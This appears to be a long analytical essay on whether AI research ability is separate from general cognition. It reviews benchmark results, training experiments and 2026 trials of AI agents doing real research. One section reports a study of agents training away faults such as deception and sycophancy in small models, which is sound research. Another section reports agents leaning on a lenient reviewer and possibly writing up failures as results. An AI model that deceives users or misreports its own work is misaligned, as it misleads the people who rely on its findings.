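The ten benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues' factor analysis come slightly closer to testing research ability. One of them, SciCode, is a set of programming problems that scientists compiled from research. It correlated at 0.92 with the general factor, so the factor accounts for about 85% of the variance in models' SciCode scores. This counts against the idea that writing code for research needs an ability unrelated to following instructions or answering exam questions, which other benchmarks in the set test. But in SciCode, a scientist has already decided what the code should do. None of the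 ten benchmarks tests research taste, the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, so a model could score highest on the general factor and have no research taste.

Average scores also hide the difference between ordinary and expert ability. Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They recommend plotting success against difficulty instead. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. A model that answers all the easy questions and half the hard ones scores 75%, and so does a model that answers half the easy questions and all the hard ones. We would expect the first pattern if expert problems need everything easy ones need and more. The second would be much more surprising, but a factor analysis of total scores could not tell the two apart.

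### Training a model on mathematics

If two abilities share a mechanism, training one should affect the other. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions from a larger model, word by word. Huan and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions, and training made those with correct final answers more likely. They then tested the copies on four benchmarks of each type, including many that had nothing to do with mathematics. These are the average scores:

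| Type of test | Before training | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but its four individual scores average 51.0. For the results in the table, the copied solutions included the larger model's long written reasoning. Another copy of the model, trained on solutions without that reasoning, improved much less at mathematics, reaching 32.3.

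Both methods in the table greatly improved the model at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also helped with other kinds of test, but copying solutions more than halved its average score on tests that need little reasoning. Training on the same mathematics problems can therefore help or harm other abilities, depending on how a model learns from them.

Some of the improvement in other reasoning is less impressive than it looks. About two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The untrained model may have scored so low partly because it had not learned to give answers in the expected form. Without the planning test, the average rose from 36.6 to 46.2 after reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5 after training the model to copy solutions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics still raised scores from 42.6 to 57.7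 on science questions and from 29.7 to 40.6 on programming, and answer format is a harder explanation to apply to those gains.

The losses may be exaggerated for the same reason. After copying solutions, the model scored 1.7 on a conversation test and 2.3 on a test of factual errors. It may have scored so low because it had started writing long mathematical solutions when a short reply was needed. If so, it may have kept much of the knowledge it needed to answer.

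Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason, using what they call a transferability index:

$$\frac{\text{average percentage gain on other tests}}{\text{average percentage gain on mathematics}}\times100$$

Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred more than those trained by copying, whatever their size. But the transfer index is unreliable because a small gain from a very low starting score counts as a huge percentage. The Qwen3 model trained on solutions without long reasoning has an index of 742 for other reasoning, even though it got worse at programming and medicine. Its mathematics hardly improved, and its planning score rose from a very low start. The controlled experiment is better evidence than the comparison of finished models, which also differ in their data and original abilities.

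To explain why the training method matters, Huan and colleagues measured how far training shifted the model's internal activity. On mathematics problems, the shift was 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after copying solutions with long reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning preserves more of what a model already knows. But on tests that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2, so the size of the shift doesn't explain why one model improved on those tests and the other became much worse.

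The words each model used more often after training may be a better clue. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed the use of words that connect the steps of an argument, such as "but" and "so", while training on copied solutions changed many kinds of word, including ones irrelevant to the problem. Perhaps reinforcement learning taught the model to question a step before going on, which would also help in science and programming. That would be a domain-general skill, like the rules for designing experiments that psychology professors applied outside their field. It would fit the added-skills answer, since teaching it in one subject improved performance in others.

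It would also fit continuity. This kind of reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model already produces one occasionally, so the training may mostly have made the model use its existing abilities more reliably. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the model from before this training many attempts at each science question and check whether it solves the ones that the trained model solves on its first attempt.

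The harm from copying solutions is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may seem. A model uses some of the same parameters for mathematics and conversation, so learning one can overwrite part of the other. But the same parameter can take part in quite different processes, just as the same spot in a brain scan can be active during different tasks.

Huan and colleagues trained only one base model in this experiment, and none of their tests involved choosing a problem or carrying out a research project. They also trained it only on mathematics. If research ability grows out of general cognition, teaching a model to reason better about everyday matters, such as why a loudspeaker hums or how to plan a journey, should make it better at research too, but they did not test this.

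## AI systems that are strong at expert problems and weak at ordinary ones, and the reverse

Some AI systems produce expert results and can do almost nothing else. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. Its developers trained it on many thousands of structures that biologists had already determined. AlphaFold also compares related proteins from different species, because two places in the amino acid chain that tend to change together over evolution probably touch when the protein folds. Its predictions are often nearly as accurate as structures found in the laboratory, each of which can take months or years to find. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

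AlphaFold can predict protein structures but can't follow a conversation or work out why a loudspeaker hums, so a machine can solve a famous scientific problem without general cognition. But predicting structures is only one stage of research. Biologists recognised the problem, spent decades collecting known structures and set up a contest to judge predictions. They still have to decide which protein is worth studying, notice when a predicted shape is implausible and work out what it means for a disease. Similarly, the antenna that Penzias and Wilson used could pick up a signal that no human ear could hear, but it couldn't do the rest of their research.

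AlphaFold is also weak evidence about how human experts think, because they mostly found protein structures by firing X-rays at crystals rather than by working out the shapes in their heads.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A system that predicts well may not have found the explanation a scientist would want. Keyon Vafa and his colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a model to predict the paths of planets. They wanted to know whether it had learned Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies as

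$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues studied a model that predicted the planets' paths very accurately. A model's predictions don't directly show what it has learned, so they gave it a small amount of information about a new task, predicting forces, and watched how it extrapolated. If the model had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to predict the forces correctly. But when they searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

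A planet's path is very nearly an ellipse that repeats, so someone who knows the ellipse and how fast the planet moves along it can predict where it will be next year without knowing why it moves that way. Kepler could do this almost eighty years before Newton published his law of gravitation. Newton's law has the advantage of also covering falling apples, comets and spacecraft. Vafa and colleagues found a similar advantage in AI models, since those that did better on their test also learned related tasks better.

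The model was trained only on orbits and was rewarded for accurate predictions, not simple laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the law did not emerge even after training on 20 billion tokens (small units of data), and investigates how the assumptions built into a model affect what it learns. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that AI can't discover laws, but it does show that an expert-level score can come from a process quite unlike an expert's.

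### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Its three common explanations have different implications for research.

Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made them extremely good at both, and we don't notice how much work these skills take. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we do it slowly and badly, so a machine has less to match. If he was right, research should be fairly easy to automate. But a skill's evolutionary age doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to automate. Seeing is far older than language, yet programs could name the objects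 in photographs quite well several years before any could write a coherent essay.

Another explanation is that AI developers have more data for some skills than for others. Mathematicians publish their proofs, but hardly anybody records the hand movements needed to fold a shirt. Even office work is poorly documented. XLANG Lab, a research group that tests how well AI uses computers, explains in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) that companies rarely share complete examples of their work because these contain sensitive data or depend on private software. Most of the public material is introductory tutorials. If this explanation is right, AI should have mixed results in research, because journals are full of finished work but contain few records of abandoned projects.

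The third explanation is that some answers are easier to check than others. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, and a computer can check a number instantly but can't easily judge whether an email is tactful. AI should then do well on the parts of research that have an exact test, such as writing code, and worse on deciding whether a question is worth asking.

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests for AI, combines the last two explanations in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argues that models can automate a field if they know enough about it and can check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning is not limited by knowledge of a field. The claim about human reasoning is too strong, since the chemists who tackled Soviet farming reasoned much less thoroughly than the specialists, and psychologists who had never worked on taste designed studies that often wouldn't have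 worked. But people can learn an unfamiliar game with hardly any relevant knowledge, and ARC Prize built its test around this ability.

### Research mathematics and unfamiliar games

In early 2026, two benchmarks made the gap between AI's expert and ordinary abilities look very large. The first was FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI runs with funding from OpenAI. A mathematician who helped write it recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that AI solved 2% of the problems when the benchmark launched in 2024. People expected AI to stay below 5% for years, but within months models were scoring 10 to 25%.

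Epoch AI therefore brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025 to write a harder set, Tier 4. They aimed for problems that a professional mathematician would work on or give to a collaborator or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. In spring 2026, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a Google system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48%. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers couldn't see them. The system pursues several lines of investigation at once and requires rounds of review. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside it, scored 19% on its own.

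The second benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting, much as the students did with the RPT key on the BigTrak tank, and then complete several levels of increasing difficulty. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the games. When the games were released in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

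Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost a fifth of a set of problems meant for professional mathematicians but hardly any games meant for the general public. These scores seem to show research ability without ordinary intelligence, but they need some interpretation.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% therefore means that somebody solved every game, not that a typical person would. ARC Prize also scores players on how few actions they take. If an AI completes a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$, its score for the level is

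$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking five times as many earns 4%. The baseline is roughly the median for people who completed the level, so about half of those people would also score below 100%.

The scoring method alone doesn't account for the models' failure, though. ARC Prize stopped a model once it had taken five times as many actions as the baseline, so any level it completed scored at least about 4%. Claude Opus 4.6's total of 0.50% therefore means it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counting later levels more heavily, as ARC Prize does.

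### How the gap closed

By September, the gap on these two benchmarks had nearly disappeared under one ARC-AGI-3 setup. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with that setup and 62.7% with another, compared with 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4.

A setup here means the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves to the game. In what ARC Prize calls the Standard harness, the model can write notes to itself, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. They preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compress the older parts of a long session so that it can keep using them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different amounts of reasoning:

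| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the second setup than with maximum effort in the first. Keeping track of earlier moves improved its score more than extra reasoning did.

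Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in July on the Standard harness. That score should be compared with 62.7%, not with the 99.9% for Astra that many reports, including TNW's, used. Claude Opus 5 had already scored 30.2% in July, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Progress was therefore very fast even without the change of setup.

OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory before it released Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the games after solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Preserving the model's reasoning and compressing long sessions tripled its score. With both settings enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test.

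ARC Prize still prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers, because it tests every model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should cope with them. The second setup seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago and would probably do much worse if they could keep only their notes.

Some setups help by supplying a strategy for a particular kind of game. One designed at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's features helped much more consistently. With them and maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they solved it.

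The rise on Tier 4 is partly due to changes in the test. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an initial review found fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. After a human review, Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. If a third of the original Tier 4 answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 67%, and the Google system's 48% would have been about 72% of that maximum. The real improvement between spring and September may therefore be much smaller than the jump from 48% to 97.6%.

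Practice may also have helped with the games. ARC Prize thinks that developers trained models on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not they meant to. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model used the puzzles' usual code for colours without being given it. Developers could make practice games for ARC-AGI-3 too, but ARC Prize tries to limit the benefit by making its private games very different from the public ones.

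ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which everyday life often lacks.

### Office work and housework

Office work is closer to everyday life. XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0 benchmark has 108 computer tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. One task is to claim travel expenses. The AI must follow written instructions, find the right amounts in messy receipts, match them with bank records, deal with an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

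The benchmark divides each task into an average of 27 checkpoints and produces two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out the calculation. If $s_i$ is the share of the marks an AI earns on task $i$, and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{partial score}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

while the full score is the percentage of tasks on which $s_i=1$. An AI that earned 90% on three tasks and 100% on a fourth would have a partial score of 92.5% but a full score of only 25%. For somebody who needs an expenses claim filed, the full score is usually more useful.

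XLANG Lab published the first results in June 2026. Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, lists later ones that developers reported themselves:

| System | Full score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% |

These scores aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic modified the tasks and the marking for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI tested Astra on only the 82 tasks that don't need an internet connection. But the difference between full and partial scores is large for all three systems that have both. On the tasks they didn't finish, Claude Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the marks and Claude Fable 5.1 earned 62%.

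The older version of OSWorld had tasks that took people about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of them, so it can clearly use a mouse and a spreadsheet. On the long tasks, models often had trouble with things people found easy. XLANG Lab found that they forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked and failed to check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

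The benchmark includes some work that isn't ordinary, such as rebuilding a part in engineering software. A person might also miss one of 27 checkpoints. But the weaknesses XLANG Lab found also matter in research, where a scientist who forgets a condition of an experiment or doesn't check a surprising result can waste months.

Housework is a different kind of test because it needs a body. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. A factory is much more predictable than a kitchen, though. Even if a robot had the same success rate with each dish at home, it would unload 30 items from a dishwasher without a mistake only about 29% of the time ($0.96^{30}\approx0.29$).

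However, a robot's failure at housework is evidence that it lacks general cognition only if the failure comes from poor perception or planning rather than clumsy hands. Stephen Hawking did theoretical physics for decades while almost completely paralysed.

### Good assistants that are poor researchers

AI systems that are strong at ordinary problems and weak at expert ones are easier to find. By late 2024, millions of people were using chatbots to draft emails, summarise documents and plan holidays, while the best models could solve only 2% of FrontierMath. Most of their users would have scored about zero, so this combination of abilities is fairly common among people too.

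Some companies build models for routine work. PYMNTS describes Meta's Muse Ember as a cheap model that does repetitive tasks while a larger one plans. This division of labour would make sense even if planning used the same mechanism as repetitive tasks and were only harder.

The rise in FrontierMath scores suggests that the assistants of 2024 were not very far from solving expert problems, since less than two years later general-purpose models could solve nearly all of a harder set. This fits the continuity answer, but it also fits the idea of added skills, because developers gave the models much more training and better tools. It fits less well with a separate mechanism, although the training could have created one.

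But Tier 4 problems don't test research taste, because someone else has chosen each question and it has a definite answer. AI systems' performance on real research is better evidence of taste.

### A double dissociation?

The contrast between AlphaFold and a chatbot reveals little about the mind, although each easily beats the other at its own job and the pair seems to form a double dissociation. Double dissociation works best with patients who started with similar brains, because a difference between them then shows what an injury has separated, whereas engineers built AlphaFold and chatbots for different purposes. AlphaFold also lacks research ability, so the pair doesn't separate research ability from general cognition.

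According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics, yet it was very bad at games that many members of the public could finish. Much of its trouble with the games went away when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves, so its low scores without that reasoning are poor evidence that it can't reason.

Google's developers set up their mathematics system to run parallel investigations and repeated reviews, which raised its score from 19% to 48%. ARC Prize deliberately gave models no such help in its official test in March. The contrast between 48% and 0.50% therefore came partly from the much greater support Google's system had.

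Comparing two similar models would be fairer. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI designed for everyday work, outscored the older GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of challenging everyday tasks. If Sol were also clearly worse than GPT-6 Astra at research mathematics, each model would beat the other at one kind of task. But Sol came within half a point of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on a difficult programming benchmark, so its abilities don't seem limited to everyday tasks. Small differences between models could also come from chance, as they did between Juola and Plunkett's simulated networks.

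The failures on long office tasks are harder to blame on the test, because the models had the information and tools they needed and often completed much of the work. They are the best evidence here that a model can be strong at expert problems and weak at ordinary ones. But hard mathematics problems with a single answer may require less ability to follow a changing situation for hours. Researchers could train a model to keep track of instructions and check its work on office tasks, then test whether it also got better at long research projects. An improvement would suggest that the two kinds of work share at least some of the skills that the models lack.

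## What AI systems do when given real research

Benchmarks leave out some of the most important decisions in research. We can divide research into six stages: choosing a problem, forming hypotheses, designing tests, running them, interpreting the results and judging their importance. Penzias and Wilson went through all six, from choosing to investigate a faint hiss to deciding that the noise they could not remove was real and mattered.

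In 2026, AI companies and independent researchers gave AI systems many real research problems. The systems were good at carrying out tests but much worse at deciding which tests were worth running and when to start again.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An AI agent is a model that can plan, run programs and use the web without a person directing every step. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public. Each paper's original authors, who had already spent months on the same question, then marked the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

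One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to design a detector for changes in the data given to models that make predictions from tables. For example, a model that predicts hospital admissions may become unreliable if the hospital starts serving a much older population.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credit for experiments. It could also ask AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software fault, extended the original deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice specific to either question.

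The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. David Africa, who marked the first, thought the choice of experiments was bizarre and that the agent had picked the traits it studied by hand. Viet Nguyen, who marked the second, objected to its main conclusion that no signal from inside the model would detect the change, because the agent had tried only a few. Both markers also found little that was new and could hardly tell what mattered in the dense writing.

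The problem was how the agents tested their first hypotheses, which both authors found similar to their own early ideas. The agents used small or artificial datasets and dropped the hypotheses when the tests failed. A small test can easily miss a real effect. For example, if the true difference between two groups is half a standard deviation, an experiment with ten cases in each group will miss it about four times in five. Someone who tests three correct hypotheses this way will reject all three more than half the time. Nobody knows whether the agents' hypotheses were correct, but the tests were too weak to rule them out.

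The agents also stopped exploring too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. Both agents gave too much weight to one outside AI reviewer, which was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. The agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated both kinds as about equally important.

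Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a better dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. It also spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are a very small sample. The markers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them to write up a negative result instead of admitting failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The detailed reviews make bias an unlikely explanation for both rejections. Stronger models have appeared since, and these results don't show how those models would perform.

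### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so an AI system doesn't have to judge its own work. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still unsolved in August 2026. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of the problems, chose 68 he considered especially interesting and difficult. AI systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing computer-checkable proofs.

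Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. With $300 and 72 hours for each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
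| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| All others | 0 of 172 | |

Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, so the fixed budget explains why Astra missed them in the official test. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the rest. If each of the 172 other attempts had had a 2% chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail would have been

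$$0.98^{172}\approx3\%$$

so the average chance was probably even lower. Astra could solve a few of the problems fairly reliably, and most were out of its reach at these budgets.

Some of the difficulty came from Lean. An earlier OpenAI model had disproved another Erdős conjecture in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because nobody had yet formalized one of the results the proof relied on. Astra may have had good ideas for some problems but been unable to turn them into Lean proofs within the budget.

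On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had earlier used to claim a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by 29 October mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, including the five that Astra had solved. Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's release. Some of the problems Astra had failed to solve therefore needed only a newer model or more effort.

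Many of the 722 manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A Lean check shows that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, or that the result is new or interesting. Bloom had already decided that solutions to the Erdős problems would be worth publishing in a high-level journal. Mathematicians still have to judge much of the rest, and reading all 722 manuscripts at one per week would take one person nearly 14 years.

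A Lean check can verify that a proof is correct, but not that its ideas are new. In August, an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented results on ten long-standing problems. OpenAI claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly. Those two proofs could still be correct, but they were less original than they first appeared.

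People also did some of the work on the August results. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that humans used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not reported how many other problems the model failed to solve. A model that solved ten problems out of 12 would be a much more reliable researcher than one that solved ten out of 1,000.

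### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a study at Anthropic in which agents tried to correct ten common faults in small language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their false beliefs. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the results so far, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

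Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for the same tests. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison strongly favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not see their scores and try again, whereas the agents' score is the best of about 150 methods. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points, the highest score would on average be about eight points too high.

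The scoring rule made the lack of feedback even more costly for the researchers. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on several tests, expressed as shares of the possible improvement. With three tests, for example,

$$\sqrt[3]{0.6\times0.6\times0}=0 \qquad\qquad \sqrt[3]{0.2\times0.2\times0.2}=0.2$$

so a method that helped a great deal on two tests and not at all on the third got nothing. An agent that received a zero could change its method, but a researcher could not. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

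However, the top-scoring method for each fault beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw, so the improvements were not just luck. The study is good evidence that agents can find useful methods when they can easily test many ideas, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed a person to give them a good research direction. They started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose the direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents seemed to need no help with research taste on this kind of problem.

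But all the agents began with a survey of human research, and they often followed it closely. Of their methods for addressing the habit of agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98% used the same general approach, which built on a published one. The agents also learned quickly whether an idea worked. Taste in choosing ideas matters more when an experiment takes months, because a researcher can then try only a few.

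### A disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude models designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets. More than 20% of the designs worked, though the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms made and tested the proteins, and that Anthropic estimates the typical rate in the field at 10 to 15%. Because people chose the targets, the result is evidence about the models' ability to design a solution but not their ability to choose a problem.

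In September, Anthropic announced a discovery in which Claude had more freedom to decide what was interesting. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they narrowed more than 200,000 possible enzymes to about 3,500 systems and then to about 20. An agent noticed DNA sequences that repeated at regular intervals beside the gene for one enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats resembled part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool.

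Anthropic's scientists then showed that bacteria make small RNA molecules from the repeated sequences. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses those molecules or that the system can edit genes. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that researchers had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic's claim is therefore that Claude was the first to notice the pattern beside it.

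Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. In *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026, first published in The New York Times), he said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had noticed the repeated sequences more than a year earlier but had not published their findings. Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the subject with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, confirmed that Mestre had been discussing the systems with other scientists for years.

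Anthropic said it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. Mestre accepts he can't be sure it used his work, and NDTV reports no established evidence that it did.

If Claude noticed the pattern independently, Mestre's account strengthens the case that it has some research taste, because specialists had thought the same systems worth years of study. The discovery is much weaker evidence of this if his drafts influenced the model. Anthropic has not published the exact prompts. A full record of the search would help determine whether the drafts influenced Claude. It would also show whether the other finalists were worth pursuing, which is a better test of taste than one success.

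Even an independent discovery would not show that Claude can choose its own problems. Mestre told the Anadolu news agency that Anthropic had given Claude a narrow problem and data that experts had already prepared (Sabah, *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası*, 2026).

### What the companies measure

In all of these studies, people chose the problem, or at least the area of research. People also usually decide which problems are important. Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to rank the significance of another collection of open problems (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first. In such cases, the AI company uses a human researcher's judgment about which problems are worth working on.

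In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

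In a post the same month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. No independent group checked either company's measurements.

A share of work can also be misleading, because it depends on what we count. Suppose an AI leads 26 tasks that take an hour each, and people lead 74 that take eight hours each. The AI leads 26% of the tasks but only

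$$\frac{26}{26+74\times8}\approx4\%$$

of the hours. Neither share would show who made the decisions that mattered most.

Both companies' claims could be accurate without contradicting Kirgis and colleagues' results. Much of AI development is engineering or improving a score, and the agents in the shadow evaluations did the engineering well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on the kind of open-ended research they tested.

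### Unreliability or missing research taste

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study may have failed because they were unreliable over long periods. They forgot instructions about how long to explore and how long their papers could be, much as models do on long office tasks. Their starting hypotheses were sensible, and an AI reviewer recognised many of the faults in their work. A system that can propose good ideas and criticise bad ones seems to have a large part of research taste, even if it can't apply that taste consistently for six days.

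Better memory might then solve much of the problem, as it did in the ARC-AGI-3 games when OpenAI preserved its models' reasoning between moves. The software fault in the main experiments repeatedly made the agents lose some of their context. It interrupted one agent 14 times and the other only five, but Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the two agents' papers.

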